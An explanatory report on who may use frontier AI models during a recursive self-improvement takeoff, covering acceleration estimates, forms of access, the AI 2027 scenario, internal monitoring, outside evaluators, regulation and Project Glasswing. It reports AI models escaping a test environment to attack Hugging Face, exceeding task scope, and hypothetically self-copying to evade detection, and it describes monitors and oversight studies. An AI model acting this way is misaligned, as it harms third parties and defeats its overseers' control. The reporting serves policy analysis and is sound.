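# Who gets access to the most capable AI systems after a recursive self-improvement takeoff

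## What a takeoff is and what access to a model means

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A takeoff is a period in which this process raises AI capability much faster than before; many writers call it an intelligence explosion. During a takeoff, somebody would have to decide who may use the strongest models, in what order and on what terms. Developers and governments already make such decisions about frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time.

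### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Companies disagree about where recursive self-improvement begins. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. Other companies count any contribution of AI to the next model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper that, in this looser sense, the process has run for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

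The looser sense is more useful for questions of access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research can accelerate substantially before AI takes over all of it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that there will be no single recognisable event and that nearly all of the automation will happen out of public view. Outsiders may therefore learn that a takeoff has begun only after insiders have made the first decisions about access.

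The case for acceleration rests on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution. The computing power available for running trained models (inference compute, as distinct from the computing power that trains them) grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Multiplied together, these make AI effort grow some 25 times a year. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent. Set both at 1 at the moment when they are equal, and total effort *t* years from that moment is

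T(t) = 1.04^t + 25^t

The total is 0.93 two years before parity, 1.0 one year before, 2 at parity, and 26 a year later. It hardly changes while AI effort is small, then doubles in the year before parity and rises thirteenfold in the year after.

Progress need not rise in proportion to effort. The Forethought paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up less. The trends also have to last until parity. Even so, the paper concludes that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months.

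### How far the process had gone by late 2026

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September the company said that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research. The Los Angeles Times explains that "led" means Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

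It is less clear how much sooner this makes the next model arrive. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November, METR published a higher estimate, that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 and roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

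The two positions are closer than they look. Four fifths of a doubling is a factor of about 1.8 from AI, with other causes supplying the rest. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and that interval is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Some of the remaining difference comes from who had seen which models. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had reported 1.7. METR's figure, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, was higher because it counted models that the company had not released.

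A doubling still falls short of a takeoff. Human researchers direct the work, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from METR's findings that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the gain look larger by comparison. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR still saw no major obstacle to further acceleration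 over the next twelve months, though Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in that finding.

### Why a short lead covers more ground

Suppose one group has a model three months before anyone else. At the 2024 pace of AI development, its lead is three months of progress. If development is twice as fast, the same lead equals six months of progress at the 2024 pace, and if it is ten times as fast, two and a half years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and that by March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctoral training. A three-month lead in a tenfold takeoff would be about as large as the gap between those models.

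This arithmetic holds the lead fixed in months, but the lead may change. If rivals speed up as much as the leader does, they reach the leader's earlier level sooner, and the gap in ability stays roughly the same. The gap widens when only the leader can use the model that causes the speed-up. Access matters in a takeoff because a frontier model becomes a tool for making the next one, so a group without it falls behind in research as well as in everything else the model can do.

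Institutions, meanwhile, still follow fixed timelines. The Forethought paper gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If progress were ten times faster, five months' worth would happen during the notice period. Five years' worth would happen during a six-month appeal, and a user who won the appeal might gain the right to use a model that was already obsolete.

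The same paper lists, among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, a seizure of power by whoever controls the strongest AI and new means of destruction such as bioweapons. It recommends that frontier access stay open to many parties, within and across countries. This helps prevent a seizure of power, but it can increase the danger from new weapons if the model can help users build them. Most disputes about access are about how much weight to give each danger.

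### The forms of access

"Access" to a model can mean at least six things, which differ in what the holder can do and how easily someone else can revoke their access.

The most powerful form of access is possession of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further. They can also remove the safeguards that limit what a user can do, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks. Nobody can switch off their copy remotely. The weights of a large model are of little use, though, without the computing power to run it.

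The next kind of access is internal deployment, which means running the model inside the company that made it. Staff can use the model before it is released, or even if it never is, and can run many copies on one problem if the company gives them the hardware. The models behind the speed-up that METR measured were unreleased and in use at Anthropic. The company can withdraw this access from any employee at any time, but it can't do the same to someone who has taken a copy of the weights.

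An outside user may also get a version of the model with fewer safeguards or none. The developer still runs it and can cut off access, but the user can get help with requests that the ordinary version refuses. Security teams want this kind of access because defenders looking for ways into a network so they can close them make much the same requests as attackers.

Most customers reach a model through an interface with safeguards, either a chat window or a connection through which their own programs send requests. The developer sets the price and the limits, and can refuse a single request or close the account. A customer who can pay to run a thousand copies of the model in parallel gets far more from the same permission than one who can pay for a single conversation.

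A weaker form of access is using a product built on the model, such as a translation tool or an assistant inside an accounting program. The product's maker chooses the task, and the user cannot give the model a different one. The user also depends on both the product's maker and the model's developer, and may not know which model the product uses.

Evaluators' access comes last because they learn about the model but get little use of it, even though they may see more than any customer does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR saw more of Anthropic's data in its autumn study there. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers saw training and computing records and the scores of unreleased models, and they interviewed staff.

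Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has few means of testing METR's judgement. That judgement is still useful because it drew on information that no customer could buy. METR had read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its view that the public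 one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had in July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who can grant or block access

Five kinds of actor can open or close these forms, and they act at different moments.

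| Actor | What it can grant or block | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every form, for as long as it alone holds the weights | Before release, when it picks the users; afterwards, at each request |
| Owner of the data centres | The computing power without which nobody can run the model | When it signs, renews or ends a contract for capacity |
| Home government | Any form that a company under its jurisdiction provides | Before release or after it, by law, order or agreement |
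| Thief of the weights | The weights, for itself and for anyone it passes them to | Once, when it copies the file |
| Publisher of open weights | The weights, for everyone | Once, on the day of publication |

Developers often own data centres themselves or publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. A developer that rents its computing power can lose the use of its own model if the data-centre owner stops providing it. Governments mostly act through companies, so an order takes effect when the developer or the data-centre owner carries it out. A government has much less control over a model whose weights are already abroad.

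Unlike the other forms of access, theft and publication can't be reversed. A developer that gives organisations access to a model can later withdraw it from some of them, but after a leak it can only hope that the thief lacks the hardware to run the model. The need for hardware is a real obstacle for a small criminal group and much less of one for a large state. It also leaves data-centre owners with some control even after the developer has lost its own.

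### What to ask of each case

All recorded decisions about access were made before any full takeoff. They show who held which control point in 2026 and how they used it, at a time when a delay of a few months set people back but was seldom decisive. Any claim about what the same people would do if progress were five or ten times faster is an inference. Inferences about the control points are firmer than inferences about anyone's willingness to share, because a model will still need weights and hardware.

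Four questions make the cases comparable: who decides on access, by what criterion, how long any exclusion lasts, and what recourse the excluded have. The person with the legal authority to cut off access and the person who can actually do it may work for different organisations. Developers and governments can select users by their role in defending computer systems, by nationality, by ability to pay or by a private judgement of trust, and an applicant can contest a published rule far more easily than an unstated one. Users excluded for three months would miss more progress in a takeoff than at the pace of 2024, so the length of an exclusion should be measured in progress as well as in weeks. The excluded may be able to appeal to the developer or go to court. Failing that, they can buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model, if one exists that is good enough for their work.

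## When developers keep the best models for their own research

A developer can decide alone who uses a model it hasn't released. During a takeoff it might give outsiders no access at all, because it could use the hardware that would serve customers to help build the next model instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how this could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues based the story on extrapolated trends and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

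### Who may use which model in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. Four of them matter for access before October 2027, when the story splits into two endings.

| Model | When OpenBrain has it | Who may use it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | At first only OpenBrain's staff | Agent-1 itself in early 2026, and the ten times cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
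| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain's staff, and the Chinese company DeepCent after spies steal the weights in February | Nothing |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain's staff, and from August close US allies in a limited form | The weaker Agent-3-mini in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain's staff | Nothing, though a leak in October reveals that the model exists |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 because several public models, one of them open-weight, have caught up with its previous model. It keeps Agent-2 for internal use. Its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Outside the company, only a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

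In July 2027 other American companies launch models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, which forces OpenBrain to release Agent-3-mini. The model is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get it one week before the public. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can give amateurs alarmingly good instructions. OpenBrain relies on the model's safeguards, which work as long as the model runs on the company's own servers.

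The public gets Agent-3-mini, a weaker version of Agent-3, four months after OpenBrain develops the full model. By June, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they otherwise would, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because the company's computing power still grows at the normal rate. At that speed, a four-month wait equals about 20 months of ordinary progress.

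Allied governments have little more access than the public. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it covers only external deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the models that stay inside the company. OpenBrain's staff can lose access too. A defence contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety.

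DeepCent has the weights of Agent-2 but progresses at half OpenBrain's pace because it has less hardware. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow it down, but they fail because the President supports the company. The White House draws up a plan to take their data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent and leave customers with no competitor to buy from.

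After the leak, the government joins the company's managers on an oversight committee. In the ending where the race continues, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 internally. Agent-4's successor reaches cabinet members and military leaders in December 2027 and the general public around mid-2028.

AI 2027 is a story, so it cannot show that a real company would behave this way. It was presented as one of many possible futures, and its writers thought that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. They saw 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to match the best human coders at much greater speed, but their median estimates were later, and in July 2025 they moved those estimates back by another year and a half. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is close to the doubling of algorithmic progress that the last version of Agent-1 brings in the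 story, although the two measures are not the same. Similar speed is little evidence of whether a company would withhold its models, because that depends on what the company would gain.

### Why a company might prefer research to sales

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, predicts that companies will release few new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources "exploding faster". Their choice depends on how much a model speeds up research and how much customers would pay for it.

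Suppose a company has just built a model better than anything on the market. All the numbers that follow are invented. If the company sells access to the new model, it earns $300 million a month more than it would by selling only its older one. If it uses the same hardware for research, each month of work brings the next model forward by *m* months, and every month gained is worth $600 million in later profit. Withholding the new model pays when

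600*m* > 300

which means when the research gains more than half a month. A model that helps researchers only slightly might bring its successor forward by a week, worth about $150 million, so the company should sell it. A model that gains a full month is worth twice as much in the laboratory as on the market.

Now a rival releases a model as good as the one the company is withholding. The company loses customers who would have kept paying for its older model, so withholding the new one costs another $150 million a month. If the rival is also likely to match the company's next model quickly, finishing that model a month sooner is worth less, say $400 million.

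| Situation (invented figures) | Monthly cost of withholding | Value of each month gained | Withholding pays if research gains more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model is as good | $300 million | $600 million | 0.5 months |
| A rival releases an equal model | $450 million | $600 million | 0.75 months |
| The rival will also match the next model soon | $450 million | $400 million | about 1.1 months |

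A company that stood to gain 0.6 months would withhold its model while it was ahead and release it once a rival caught up. If it stood to gain two months, it would withhold the model in all three situations. On these assumptions, competition prompts releases early in a takeoff, when models help research only moderately, but loses much of that effect later. The example ignores price competition, which would make a release less attractive by reducing what the company could earn from the new model.

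A company can also divide its hardware among several uses. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 per cent of its computing power and spends another 25 per cent on experiments. Additional copies help less and less if they have to wait for experiments to finish, so at some point the company does better to sell the remaining capacity. A small, cheap model can serve more customers with that capacity, so something like Agent-3-mini is a natural compromise. The company could also sell software or other products made with the withheld model, without giving customers access to the model itself.

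Even a company with spare hardware has a reason to keep its best models private. A competitor can use a released model in its own research, or train a new model on the released model's answers, and skip steps that the leader paid for. OpenAI claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. To make such copying harder, OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users.

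The cost of hardware is the strongest pressure on developers to sell access to their models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so it needs investors even while it sells its best public models. If it stopped selling, investors would have to cover nearly all of its costs. They might agree if they expected the next model to earn far more, but a company that cannot persuade them has to keep selling.

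### What companies kept inside in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a developer's use of its own models. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, rates research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Epoch AI developed the scale. Research that Claude "led", which counts as AL4, rose from under 1 per cent of the total in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI carries out large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

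The company produced these ratings itself from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-generated work. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to come from lenient grading alone, but the exact share deserves little weight.

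In August, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that work through a task with little human guidance) active at any one time. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. AI therefore does most of the supervising of AI research inside the company.

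Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI-driven research used. The argument about withholding depends on how the company splits its hardware between research and customers, which neither figure measures. The index also does not separate released from unreleased models, so some of the agents may have run on the same Claude that customers can buy.

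OpenAI's researchers also use a lot of computing power. Each uses an average of about $600 worth of tokens (the small units of text by which companies measure use) a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Over 250 working days, the average comes to about $150,000 per researcher. A company willing to spend this much on its own staff's use of models clearly values what the models add to its research.

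OpenAI has kept several models internal for at least some time. In July 2026, two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The public had no access to one of them, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has also acknowledged unreleased models for mathematics and for long-running tasks. But every model goes through a period of testing before release, and a developer may hold one back for reasons unrelated to a head start in research. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release the next version of Astra, its leading model, because the new version did not stay within the scope of its tasks. As with Agent-2, caution and self-interest can lead to the same decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

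Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing strong models. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to gain more subscriptions through agents and coding tools. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors who put in that much money will want the companies to make sales.

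OpenAI also has a safety argument for releasing models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more people could then help society withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They compared this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The argument addresses the worry that a small group with sole access to the best models could use them to seize power. It also fits OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company sells subscriptions, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to releasing any particular model by a set date.

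What these companies did in 2026 fits the worked example with a small research gain and several close competitors, where selling still pays. It doesn't show what they would do with a model that sped up research tenfold.

### What outsiders can learn about internal models

Anthropic pointed out in June that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up work inside a laboratory. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies could use AI internally to automate their research with little outside oversight. A loss of control over the models, or a dangerous concentration of power, might then go unnoticed until it was too late to respond.

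For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined internal models at four companies from 16 February to 16 March, and could also read the models' raw reasoning. Reports of this kind soon become outdated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk report for February, which made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR reviewed it in the spring, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

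Letting outside evaluators stay longer inside the companies could shorten this delay. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Anthropic repeated its plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

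Apollo's assignment comes closest to addressing internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

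The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI concedes that this covers less than METR had proposed. They have not yet agreed on the scope of a second study, on OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. These tests check whether a model behaves as intended. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

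Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

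Access to employees matters because there is too much material for a small team to read, and a well-informed employee could tell the team where to look. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers complained that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

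The November assessments should still produce better evidence about how OpenAI's internal models behave. But none of the four groups is responsible for finding out how long OpenAI keeps its best models to itself, or how much of its hardware goes to research. METR's heavily redacted autumn study of Anthropic came closer to those questions.

### Which rules bind the companies

California law covers models used inside a company. SB 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, which the public has no right to see. The state can seek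 fines if they fail to comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce severe risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office. Most of the Act's duties apply only when a company puts a model on the European market, so much of the Act might not apply to a developer that used a model only for its own research in the United States. OpenBrain's agreement with Britain similarly excludes its internal models. Neither the European code nor either of the two American laws gives outsiders a right to use unreleased models.

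President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each also promised to have an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the results. The accord does not specify who should have access to a model or when, and a separate White House framework covers limits on staff use of models before release.

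CNA (2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed on dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. A company that misses a date breaks a public promise and may embarrass itself, but the Accord provides no penalty. Its signatories left open turning the steps into law later. OpenAI said that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, so the Accord has already given companies a reason to let evaluators in. Those agreements may bind OpenAI and the four groups as contracts, but OpenAI helped write the terms and the public cannot enforce them.

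Older, more general laws may have more force. On the day OpenAI signed the agreements, California's attorney general sued it over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that unsafe testing and misleading statements about it broke unfair competition law, and that the testing was also a public nuisance. It wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An injunction could restrict how OpenAI tests a model that no customer has used, which would give a court some control over internal deployment. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

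## How Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), companies and nonprofits that maintain important software would use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic chose the participants itself, though it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be best placed to run such security work in the medium term.

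### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic says it is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, and on its own turned ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

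The evidence for Mythos Preview is better than a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-2 implies. Some critics suspected a sales pitch, and ProMarket noted that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it had warned of never came. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

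Anthropic also said that it had no safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and to release models as capable as Mythos Preview widely once the safeguards worked.

### The first partners and the terms of use

Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that the named companies were to share what they learned with the wider industry.

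Anthropic gave the partners access for defensive work, though the model could have helped them with much else. They could scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent.

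Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and participants would pay for the model once those ran out. It also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. The credits mattered most to partners without large budgets, because thoroughly searching a big codebase takes a lot of inference compute, which they would otherwise have had to pay for themselves.

### How Anthropic chose the next 150

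On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company wanted organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Counting the people harmed gives priority to software that many others depend on. A hypothetical water utility that serves 2 million people falls far short of 100 million, but a company that supplies control software to 60 such utilities reaches 120 million. If that supplier repairs its code, all 60 utilities benefit once they install the update. Many of the new partners were suppliers of this kind, and others came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

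The 100 million figure applied to most partners but not all, and Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it made the estimate or how badly an attack had to affect someone for that person to count. An organisation that Anthropic left out therefore could not calculate whether it had met the general rule.

Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The announcement does not list them, but they matter because a criminal who stole an employee's login at a poorly protected partner could use the model without breaking into Anthropic, and might also find the partner's list of unfixed flaws. However, the organisations with the weakest security, which most need help, are the least likely to meet the requirements.

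### The argument for giving defenders access first

In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon say they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report proposed that developers give cyber-capable models to small coalitions of "keystone defenders", organisations whose software or services many others rely on. It mentioned Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which joined Glasswing a year later.

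The argument starts from the fact that finding flaws is equally useful for attack and defence. If a developer withholds a model that can do this from everyone, the public is protected only until somebody else builds a similar one, publishes its weights or steals it. Attackers would then have the new tool before defenders had had time to use it. But if the developer releases the model to everyone on the same day, attackers can act faster. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to fix it, test the repair and get users to install it.

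Giving defenders the model first creates a head start during which they can close flaws that attackers can't yet find. A flaw is closed in time if

time to find + time to report + time to repair + time to install < head start

Suppose defenders take one week to find a flaw, three to report it, two to repair it and eight to get the repair onto users' machines. They finish in 14 weeks, well within a six-month head start. If a queue makes reporting take 20 weeks instead of three, the total rises to 31 weeks, and attackers get the tool before the defenders finish. All these durations are invented except the two weeks for a repair, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview.

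The developer should therefore start with the defenders whose repairs protect the most people and widen access as they fix the worst flaws. It should restrict more dangerous models more tightly. A model with modest skills can go to everyone, while one that gives small criminal groups the abilities of a state should at first go to very few. Even then, the developer could search for flaws on behalf of organisations it would not trust with the model.

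Giving defenders early access works only if they finish their repairs before the head start ends, attackers don't get the same capability in the meantime, and the developer can tell defenders from attackers. A takeoff would make all three conditions harder to meet. If rivals caught up five times faster, a six-month head start would shrink to about five weeks, but users would not necessarily install updates any sooner.

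### Whether defenders could repair the flaws in time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had repaired, but there are signs that the larger companies kept up. One is Mozilla's work on Firefox, and another is that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many repairs as usual.

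Open-source maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly. By then, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already flooded with poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

Anthropic publishes a running count of reported flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

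| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog alone. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and because about 3,200 of the reports skipped outside review and may include false alarms. But the dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once maintainers release the repair, and users may not have installed it.

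Outside reviewers were a bottleneck too. Claude models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, but security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, judging 94 per cent of those to be real.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the public records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 per cent. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger showed 202. His company competes for the attention of the same customers, but anyone can check the mismatch in the records. The severity gap is a reason to discount the 10,000 figure, though even if the partners overrated their flaws as much as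 Claude did, more than half would still be serious.

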